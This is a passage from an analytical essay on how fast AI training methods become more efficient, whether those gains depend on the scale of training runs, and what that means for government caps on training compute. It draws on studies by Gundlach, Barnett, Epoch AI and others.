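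Even the 3× that remains after removing hardware would overstate what developers could do under a cap. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold by training a model for longer takes roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute, which a developer already at the cap could not use. If Byrnes is right about distillation, the fall in prices also depends on better teacher models, and developers would stop producing those if nobody could train larger models.

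### What the range means for a cap

If a government tightens a cap, better methods will in time bring developers back to the capability they could reach before. The wait depends on the rate of progress:

years = log(tightening factor) / log(annual efficiency gain)

The table shows how long it would take to offset a cap 10 or 100 times tighter. A factor of 100 separates 10^26 FLOP, which the largest training runs have probably now passed, from the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

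| Efficiency gain per year | 10 times tighter | 100 times tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13× (3× after Whitfill's first-pass correction) | 19 years | 38 years |
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50× | 7 months | 14 months |

Across Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year, the delay from tightening a cap tenfold ranges from more than three years to just over half a year. These times assume that efficiency would keep improving under a cap at the rate researchers measured while compute was growing.

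Which row applies depends partly on whether anyone has already reached the capability in question. The direct method measures how quickly later developers catch up with an existing model. They know the result is possible, may know roughly how the first developer did it, and can often train on the first model's outputs. A cap set well below the largest existing models would leave all of these advantages in place, unless its rules counted the compute of the model being copied from, so the faster rates apply. Developers under a cap set at the current frontier would have no stronger model to copy, and their progress beyond it would probably be slower.

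The rate also determines how quickly a government would have to lower a cap to keep a particular capability out of reach. *The Closing Window* (2026), which quotes a range of 3× to 60× a year for efficiency gains, points out that the capability would eventually come within range of small, unmonitored clusters. To hold capability constant for five years, a government that started with a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to lower it to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP if efficiency grew 2× a year, and to 4 × 10^22 if it grew 3× a year. Five H100s at full speed could complete that second run in about three months. At 10× a year, the cap would have to fall to 10^20 FLOP, a run that a single H100 could complete in 28 hours at full speed.

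These figures depend on the assumption that efficiency gains are as large in small training runs as in big ones. If they are, an error in the estimated rate compounds each year. A government that planned its cap reductions around 2× a year when the true rate was 3× would have a cap about eight times too high after five years. If the true rate was 10×, the cap would be about 3,000 times too high.

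## Are efficiency gains smaller when training runs are smaller?

The biggest improvement on record, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gives a fairly modest efficiency gain in tiny models and a far larger one in large models. Most of the other changes that researchers have tested one at a time give small gains that vary little with size. If that pattern is general, the rates in the previous section reflect both the invention of better methods and growing returns on old inventions as training runs got bigger. Researchers could still invent better methods under a cap, but the returns on old ones could not keep growing in this way.

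### The gain as a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) allows for scale-dependent improvements by treating the compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute, f(C). If a developer trains a model the old way with compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C). For the method in the first section, f(C) is 3 at 10^26 FLOP and 1.5 at 10^24 FLOP.

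When prediction error, or loss, is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, each method appears as a downward-sloping line. The efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between two methods' lines. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every level of compute, and the improvement is scale-invariant. If the new method's line is steeper, the lines spread apart as compute increases, and the gain grows.

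The lines are straight only after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. Gundlach and colleagues put that part at 1.9 and fitted each method with this equation:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

A sets the height of the line and α its steepness. When two methods reach the same loss, the gain f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α_old / α_new). If both methods have the same α, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant. Gundlach and colleagues estimated an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, which gives an exponent of 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. Between 10^15 and 10^25 FLOP, the advantage would grow about 600-fold if the lines stay straight over that range.

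### Putting old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 estimate. They began with ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing one part of the model with an older version and measuring how much efficiency the model lost.

The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the normalisation step from after each block of calculations to before it. This step keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range. Adam, the now-standard rule for adjusting parameters, was 1.67× as efficient as the older rule. Rotary encoding, a newer way of encoding word order, gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function, a small formula applied throughout the model, gave 1.17×. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

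These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reverting four parts at once. Multiplying the gains measured for each part separately predicted that the modern version would be 3.55× as efficient as the retro one, but it was 1.33× as efficient. From LSTM to modern transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7× gain and they found 7.9×. Their explanation is that parts work better with other parts from the same period. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in the modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

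Published gains for single components are therefore a poor basis for estimating total progress. They also tend to be too high at first, because papers that introduce a component report larger gains for it than later papers that include it only for comparison. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100× of the 22,000× gain, even after allowing for improvements they took from the literature.

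### Two changes that grew with scale

To look for the rest of the efficiency gains, they trained tiny transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, then compared the slopes of their scaling curves. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, which are several generations older than H100s.

At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer was 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM. At a loss of 4.4, which takes a transformer nearly 30 times more compute, the fitted lines give a gap of 25× to 30×. But the retro transformer had almost the same slope as the modern one (0.089 against 0.093), so the parts added since 2017 shifted the line but barely changed its slope. Replacing Adam with the older optimizer didn't change the slope much either.

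The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake in how developers divided extra compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published a formula under which a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times more text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla project found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction by assuming that the Chinchilla equations are correct. Under their formula, the gain grows with the size of the run, from almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP to about 7× at 10^23 and more than 40× at 10^25.

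In total, the revised version of the paper accounts for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, or a little over 2× a year. The two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, together contribute roughly 1,260×, which is 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes only about 2.7×, and most of that is an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which the paper took from the literature.

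Much of the commentary quotes larger figures from the paper's first version: gains of 6,930× by 2023 and 21,400× by 2025, with 91% of the 2025 gain coming from the two changes. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where Gundlach works, still gives the 91% figure in its summary, and Epoch AI and Forethought also use first-version numbers.

None of these totals is precise. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's slope and the transformer's by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the 3,360× total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant, so that finding is much more robust than the total.

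### Progress compared with what?

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. One example is a series of otherwise identical modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows 63% a year, because compute has been growing about 4.2× a year and the transformer's advantage grows with it. Their gain over "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, stays constant at 2×.

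Byrnes described this effect, and the estimates in the previous section don't account for it. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the statistical models mostly assume that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, and the direct method has too little data to detect whether they do.

The sensible baseline for measuring progress under a cap is the best method available when the cap begins, trained with as much compute as the cap allows. Compute at the limit then stays constant, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM stops growing. Only new methods or better data can raise effective compute further.

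Forethought estimated how much this changes the historical rate. On the first version's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. In runs held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. By the formula in the previous section, developers improving at the slower rate would need 3.6 years instead of 1.9 to make up for a tenfold tightening of a cap.

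Future progress will probably be slower than even the 13-month figure implies. Most of the 155× gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which can't be repeated. Without the switch, the gain is about 2.7× over the eight years, or 1.13× a year, which matches the slowest rate in the previous section's last table.

### Do other improvements behave the same way?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had earlier divided improvements along similar lines. It calls an advance "compute-dependent" if it brings little benefit, or does harm, at small scale but helps at large scale. Using published results, it estimates gains of 20× to 50× from the transformer and 7× to 11× from mixture-of-experts models, compared with about 1.7× each from two "compute-independent" changes, rotary encoding and layer normalisation. Josephson's claim that the largest advances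 needed a great deal of compute is based on this study. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They tested two less resource-intensive forms of attention, the transformer's central step. Both made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, where 1 means no change. In the larger model the gains were 0.93 and 0.96. These results fit the definition of compute-dependence only in a limited way, because neither change improved efficiency at either size.

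The supposedly compute-independent changes (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) together gave a 3.48× gain in the smaller model but only 1.80× in the larger one. If that decline continued, these changes would help a large model very little. However, two sizes can't establish a trend, and both models trained for the same 50,000 steps, when the full-size version needs about 600,000 to finish learning. The experiment is better evidence that gains can change with model size than that anyone can tell in advance which changes depend on compute.

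Mixture-of-experts models are a stronger test, because other researchers have measured them in much larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues treated the efficiency gain from these models as a constant 2×. Forethought cites two studies to argue that this is probably too low and that the gain grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained over 300 models and predicted a gain of more than 7× over dense models at 10^22 FLOP. It then tested the prediction by training one model of each kind on the same trillion tokens, and the mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one with less than a seventh of the compute. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimated a gain of 20× at 10^20 FLOP, rising past 40× above 10^25 FLOP.

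The two studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows only slowly with compute. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply that the gain rises about 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, and Tian and colleagues' formula implies about 25% for the design they recommend. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with the same increase.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They trained transformers that gain extra layers partway through training, on the theory that models learn simple patterns early and need depth only later. The gain over a standard transformer was 1.55× at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8× at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7× at 10^25. The run at 1.2 × 10^21 used eight times more compute than any run used to fit the curve, and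 its gain matched the curve's prediction. So some new methods do have steeper slopes, at scales a thousand times beyond those that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But Chen and colleagues also say that improvements with a constant gain are more common. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes an improvement whose gain looks constant. Mixing transformer layers with recurrent ones, which carry a running memory as LSTMs do, made training more efficient, but the slopes were statistically indistinguishable between 60 million and 760 million parameters.

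Gains can also shrink, or appear to shrink, as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tested ten optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters. The advantage of the best newer ones over AdamW, the usual choice, fell from 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that three such optimisers kept an advantage of nearly 1.4× from 0.19 billion to 1.4 billion parameters when their settings were adjusted correctly for model size. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage soon disappeared.

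Krajewski and colleagues found that the efficiency gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with scale when the amount of training text and the size of each expert are both allowed to vary. This similarly reverses a conclusion from 2022 that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models as both grew. They attribute the earlier result to experiments that kept the amount of text and the expert size fixed.

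| Improvement | Gain in smaller runs | Gain in larger runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM | 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 | 25–30× at a loss of 4.4 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Mixture of experts over dense | 20× at 10^20 FLOP | Over 40× past 10^25 FLOP (projected) | Krajewski and colleagues |
| Adding layers during training | 1.55× at 10^20 FLOP | 1.8× at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | Chen and colleagues |
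| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48× at 50 million parameters | 1.80× at 110 million | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Newer optimisers over AdamW | 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters | 1.1× at 1.2 billion | Wen and colleagues |
| Newer optimisers, settings adjusted for size | Nearly 1.4× at 190 million parameters | Nearly 1.4× at 1.4 billion | Qiu and colleagues |

### From tiny models to a cap at the frontier

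The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stop at around 10^18 FLOP, while their estimates run to 10^23. Epoch AI objects that this extends the fitted lines by five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might itself depend on scale. Even the gap of 25× to 30× seems to involve some extrapolation. Epoch AI reports that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, but on the fitted line an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4.

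Any likely cap would be higher still. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger than the biggest of these experiments, and a cap of 10^26 would be a hundred million times larger. The paper's "frontier" of 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025 is also well below the real one, because it follows the trend for notable models in general.

The LSTM's slope is the least certain part of the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search for the best settings at every size might narrow the gap or even change the slope. This is a serious worry because, in the dispute over optimisers, the wrong settings were enough to create a trend. Their transformer slope agrees with other published work, which is reassuring but is little evidence for the LSTM slope.

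The results also cover only part of what developers do. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one collection of web text, so they couldn't measure the benefit of using better text. They cite a study in which one carefully selected dataset gave a claimed 10× gain, though most common web datasets were within 3× of each other. The results also leave out post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning is strongly scale-dependent, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured an f(C) for it.

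The 88% is therefore a share of the pre-training gains that the paper could account for, not of all AI progress. Those gains would have to be about 6.5 times as large to reach 22,000×. Epoch AI also observes that models improved during a recent year when training compute grew little. Scale dependence can't easily explain that improvement, and better data seems a likelier cause.

Under a cap at the frontier, developers would keep past gains. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, for example, they would still have the transformer's full advantage at that size. A cap well below the frontier would make scale-dependent methods less valuable, by an amount that depends on their slopes. Suppose a government lowers the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. If the trends above hold at those sizes, the gain from adding layers during training would fall by about a fifth, and the gain from mixture-of-experts designs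 by a quarter to somewhat more than a third. An improvement with a slope advantage like the transformer's would lose about 70% of its gain. Methods developed for the largest runs should therefore keep most of their value in runs a hundred times smaller, unless their gains grow with scale as steeply as the transformer's.

### Why future gains could be larger than past ones

The slow progress at 10^18 FLOP between 2017 and 2025 probably understates how fast progress would be under a cap. During those years, the leading developers were choosing methods for much larger runs and had little reason to care whether those methods also helped tiny ones. If 10^18 FLOP had been the limit for everyone, more people would have worked on making training efficient at that scale, and they would probably have found more improvements.

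The guesses about nanochat in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* give a rough idea of the rate of progress at a somewhat larger scale. Byrnes credits a 5× gain to better learning algorithms, which works out to 1.26× a year. That is still slow, but on a logarithmic scale it is roughly twice as fast as 1.13× a year.

Forethought makes a broader argument for uncertainty. Suppose each level of compute has its own pool of useful improvements, and researchers can start on a pool only when they have enough compute for runs of that size. The size of the pool at 10^18 FLOP is then a poor guide to the size of the pool at 10^26, which researchers have only recently begun to explore and which could be much larger or smaller. Learning that past progress depended on scale lowers the estimate of how fast methods improved at fixed compute, but it also gives less reason to expect future progress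 to resemble past progress.

If someone found a successor that improved on the transformer as the transformer improved on the LSTM, with the same two slopes and the same head start, f(C) would be in the thousands at 10^26 FLOP. A developer at the cap could get that gain immediately, without more compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that such methods may exist but thinks they are probably hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them already. How much compute the search would need is a separate question.

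Ho's argument assumes that researchers would recognise a steeper slope when they saw one, but Chen and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Growing a model during training is an old idea, and earlier studies reported gains at only one or a few sizes. Chen and colleagues suggest the effect on the slope went unnoticed because nobody had tuned each design separately and compared them across a range of compute budgets. Other published methods may also have steeper slopes that nobody has measured, although the one Chen and colleagues found gives an efficiency gain of less than 3× even at 10^25 FLOP.

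## How much compute does it take to discover an improvement?

Most improvements that developers have described publicly took far less compute to find than a modern training run uses. All the models in "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which a single H100 could perform in 11 hours at full speed. Yet AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than training the models they release. At least one person who has trained a very large model also reports that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in big ones.

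People disagree partly because they use "discovery" for several activities. In the narrow sense, it means having an idea and getting the first evidence that it works. Validation means checking that the idea still works in runs as large as those where developers want to use it. Developers benefit only once they use it in those runs, and the benefit can grow with the size of the run, as it did with the transformer.

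The Chinchilla correction shows that discovering an improvement can take much less compute than testing it at scale. DeepMind trained several hundred small models to find the correction, and Barnett puts the compute for those experiments at 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind then checked the result by training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five times as much as the experiments. Other developers could then apply the result to much larger runs.

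A cap on single training runs stops developers from validating or using an idea at scales above the cap. It blocks discovery only if the first evidence for the idea requires a run larger than the cap. A cap on total compute can restrict discovery, validation and use.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the first systematic attempt to measure how much compute it takes to develop innovations. The study covers 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including some inherited from earlier versions. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open ones of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. Where the paper gave enough information,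 Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

The experiments for the transformer all ran on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. FlashAttention took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP to develop, on hardware about as fast as two or three H100s. ZeRO, a way of splitting up what chips must hold in memory during training, took almost no FLOP but needed hardware equivalent to 50 H100s. Its developers had to show that it worked across many chips, but they didn't have to train a model to completion, because ZeRO doesn't change the mathematics of training. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, nearly all of them for this reason. At the other extreme, a method that trains models to predict several tokens ahead took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly ten thousand times as much as the transformer.

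Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various total-compute caps. If each study could use only as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, about half would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and suggests combining them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

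That half is not representative, however. The table below, counted from Barnett's data, shows how many innovations fit within different limits. The third column leaves out the 13 that only make the same calculation run faster, since these do little for a developer under a cap on FLOP.

| FLOP allowed per study | All innovations (36) | Excluding faster versions of the same calculation (23) | Introduced in 2024 (8) |
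|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 10^21 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 16 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 23 | 8 |

A cap of 10^21 FLOP, close to GPT-2's level, would have allowed half of all the innovations, but fewer than a third of the 23 and none of the most recent ones. It would have blocked much of the work that improves model performance per FLOP.

The bottom row is more relevant to the caps people have proposed. Every study in the catalogue used less than 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a single run. Barnett's figures add up all the runs in a study, so the largest individual runs were smaller still. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which together account for most of the gains Gundlach and colleagues could explain, both fit within 10^24 FLOP, even counting Chinchilla's 70-billion-parameter model.

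The result for eight H100s is less reliable because thirteen of the innovations, including all eight from 2024, have no hardware figure. A hardware cap also delays research more than it prevents it. At full speed, eight H100s could repeat the transformer experiments in under an hour and a half, and the largest study in the catalogue in about 18 months.

### Rising requirements

Barnett finds that the total compute used per study to develop innovations grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×), excluding innovations that used almost no FLOP. The combined speed of the hardware grew 2.14× a year (1.44× to 2.76×). The computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3× a year over the same period, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

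If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses a significant amount of compute will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, even though developers used 10 to 100 times as much to train the leading models of 2025.

But researchers may be using more compute without needing more. Studies with more hardware also tended to use more FLOP, as we'd expect if researchers run bigger experiments whenever they have the chips. And 2.53× a year is slower than the growth of the largest training runs, which has been about 5× a year. The typical study in the catalogue has therefore fallen further behind the frontier each year, yet developers have still adopted the results in some of the best open models. That would be surprising if discovery required runs close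 to the frontier.

### What the totals leave out

Barnett describes the totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Papers mostly report the experiments that worked and leave out failed ideas and early trials. They also build on older work that Barnett doesn't count. Many of the original papers contain no large-scale validation, because others did it later.

The catalogue includes both the original study and a later developer's tests for only two improvements. One is fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete a gap in a text. The original study used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's validation used 8.6 × 10^22. The other is predicting several tokens ahead. DeepSeek tested its own version with 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what the original study used. Confirming that these ideas worked for a new developer therefore took about as much compute as the original research,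 or less. However, this is a small sample, and the figures exclude the compute DeepSeek used on ideas it tried and rejected.

If including failures and early trials made every total in the table 10 times larger, 29 of the 36 innovations would still fit within 10^24 FLOP. If it made them 100 times larger, 24 would still fit. A budget of 10^24 FLOP per innovation would therefore block much research only if the published experiments account for a very small part of the compute actually used, which is possible at the leading labs.

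Barnett also could not study innovations that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep secret. These companies run the largest experiments, and their methods may take more compute to develop than published ones. The study leaves out post-training. It also counts every innovation equally, so a new way of splitting text into tokens has the same weight as the transformer.

A cap may also slow progress less than the count suggests. The totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but they may have needed less, since people with plenty of compute have little reason to economise. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones earlier, and choose ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett suggests that they might also turn toward methods that suit smaller training runs, which are the methods a capped developer would want anyway.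 Papers written when compute was relatively abundant don't show how large these savings would be.

### Can small experiments identify what works in large models?

Critics dispute Josephson's claim that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute. They point out that some of the advances Josephson lists began with very little. The final training runs in the first papers on the transformer and on mixture-of-experts language models used around 10^19 FLOP each, about ten million times less than the largest runs today. The researchers may well have got their first good results with even less.

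On this view, whether an improvement works better in large models matters much less than whether researchers can predict from small runs that it will be worth using in a large one. Sometimes they can predict this without training anything. Josephson cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, as an advance that helps little in small models. Critics answer that anyone could have calculated the savings for a large model from the design.

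Where calculation isn't enough, researchers use scaling laws. To compare two methods, they fit a curve to each method's results in small runs, as Gundlach and colleagues did, and extend both curves to the size of the run they are planning. For example, training one model with each method at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP takes about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total. If researchers try ten settings for every model, they need 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 0.2% of a run of 10^25 FLOP. Barnett estimates that Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3 took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a similar share of the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

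This method can in principle find an improvement that does nothing in small models, provided its advantage grows steadily with scale. But extending a curve a long way turns small errors into large ones. Suppose two methods perform equally at 10^19 FLOP and the new one appears 1.1 times as efficient at 10^21. If the trend continues, the new method will be about 1.33 times as efficient at 10^25. If the 10% difference was noise, it will be no better. One expensive mistake of this kind was the 2020 scaling law that the Chinchilla project corrected, which developers had followed for two years.

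Practitioners at the frontier are more sceptical of small tests. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can also miss good ideas. Epoch AI's examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the training that produces reasoning models. Either would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, but both probably became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. People could have had these ideas much earlier, and in some cases did, but they needed larger models to see whether the ideas would work.

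The transformer's history and Paino's experience are compatible. A lab might have 100 ideas, of which 10 would help a large model. If 8 of the good ideas and 18 of the 90 bad ones pass a small test, the lab needs 26 large tests instead of 100, though it has unknowingly lost two good ideas. More than two-thirds of the ideas that passed the small test will then fail the large one, as Paino describes, even though the small test removed most of the bad ideas.

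The transformer may also have been unusually easy to recognize as an improvement. Even a rough experiment will clearly show a gain that makes a model several times more efficient, but noise can hide a gain of 5%. If most of today's progress comes from many small gains, historical examples of huge ones will make discovery seem to take less compute than it does.

The dispute matters less for a cap on single runs. The problem Paino raises is that an idea tested at one size may fail at a larger size, but a developer limited to 10^26 FLOP per run can test an idea in a run as large as any it is allowed to do. When the cap ends, developers will have methods that nobody has tried in larger runs. Some of these will fail there, so part of any jump in effective compute may have to wait for validation.

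The dispute matters a great deal under a total-compute cap, because the 26 large tests in the example would count toward the same limit as the final model. A lab without enough compute for them would have to rely on its small tests.

### How much compute goes to experiments

The available figures suggest that final training runs use a small part of AI companies' research and development (R&D) compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies, estimating the cost of the runs that produced each company's released models.

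| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The OpenAI figure is less certain. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last part of the year. It also had to assume how OpenAI's accounts spread research costs over time, and to estimate the cost of GPT-4.5 from a cluster of between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

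The remaining 77% to 90% of the spending paid for testing ideas, but also for generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. These percentages are shares of spending, not FLOP, and chips sit idle more often during experiments because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. If OpenAI's other R&D work used its chips half as efficiently as the final runs did, the final runs' 10% of spending would correspond to about 18% of the FLOP.

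Even so, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs would buy far more compute than Barnett's totals. At about $2 an hour for an H100, it would pay for about 2.25 billion hours. With the chips running at a fifth of their rated speed, that is 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to repeat the largest study in Barnett's catalogue about 4,000 times. Some of the gap must come from failures and validation that papers leave out, and some comes from data generation. Labs may also run experiments of modest value because they can afford to. The spending shows that OpenAI thought the extra compute was worth buying, but we can't infer from it how much slower the company's research would have been without that compute.

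Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive on whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs is consistent with this idea, but Z.ai's isn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, though that figure is probably too low because the total still includes those models' research costs. In a separate essay, Epoch AI notes that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying others has not removed their need to experiment.

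Newer figures show the totals growing but don't give the split. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's total R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025.

If the old proportions still roughly hold, a cap on single runs leaves most research compute untouched. A cap on total compute forces labs to choose between final runs and experiments. If a lab uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs and a cap cuts its R&D compute to a tenth, it could train a final model as large as before, but it would have nothing left for experiments. If it kept the old proportions instead, its final model and its experiments would each get a tenth of their previous compute.

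## Can better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raise capability under a cap?

Developers can raise a model's capability without enlarging its pre-training run. They can choose or write better training text, train the model further with reinforcement learning, or let the finished model work longer on each question. All three would probably keep helping under a cap. Better text takes little compute and helps small runs at least as much as large ones. Reinforcement learning has brought big gains with little compute, but those gains depend on the pre-trained model, and further gains take increasing amounts of compute. Longer reasoning moves much of the compute from training to use, where a training cap doesn't apply.

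### How much past progress came from data

Epoch AI credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best case that most measured algorithmic progress really comes from better data. Millidge compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 is far more capable, though the two have nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers added huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge also cites spending on labelled data. Surge AI and Scale AI, which sell it, each had revenues of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI developers.

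This argument rests on experience more than measurement, but Millidge suggested a way to test it: train old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same compute. Patel and Han published such an experiment in September 2026. They took one public training recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest came from OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from a far larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text.

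On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× and the newest recipe gave 3.7×. The newest recipe on the newest data was about 15× as efficient as the oldest recipe on the oldest data, less than the 44× that multiplying the two gains would give. That is an improvement of 1.57× a year. At that rate, developers would need about five years to make up for a tenfold cut in a compute cap.

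The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models and only for pre-training. Both the oldest and newest recipes are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs, and it would miss any later improvement that helps only in large runs. Patel and Han also warn that data quality may matter less in larger models, which have capacity to spare for poor text. They think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A developer whose runs can't grow has less use for that, so data might account for an even bigger share of progress under a cap.

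### Filtering is worth more when compute is scarce

There is fairly good evidence that the best way to filter text depends on the size of the run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes more than 500 training runs of roughly 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Models trained on the web pages most similar to benchmark questions needed 4.7 times less compute than models trained on unfiltered pages to reach the same average score. The best filter kept only the most similar 3% of the text at 10^20 FLOP, but the most similar 30% at 10^23, because larger models gained more from variety.

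Some of the 4.7× gain comes from specialisation. The gain ranged from 1.8× on one benchmark to 10.4× on another, and on a separate set of tests the model did slightly worse than a model trained with a standard filter.

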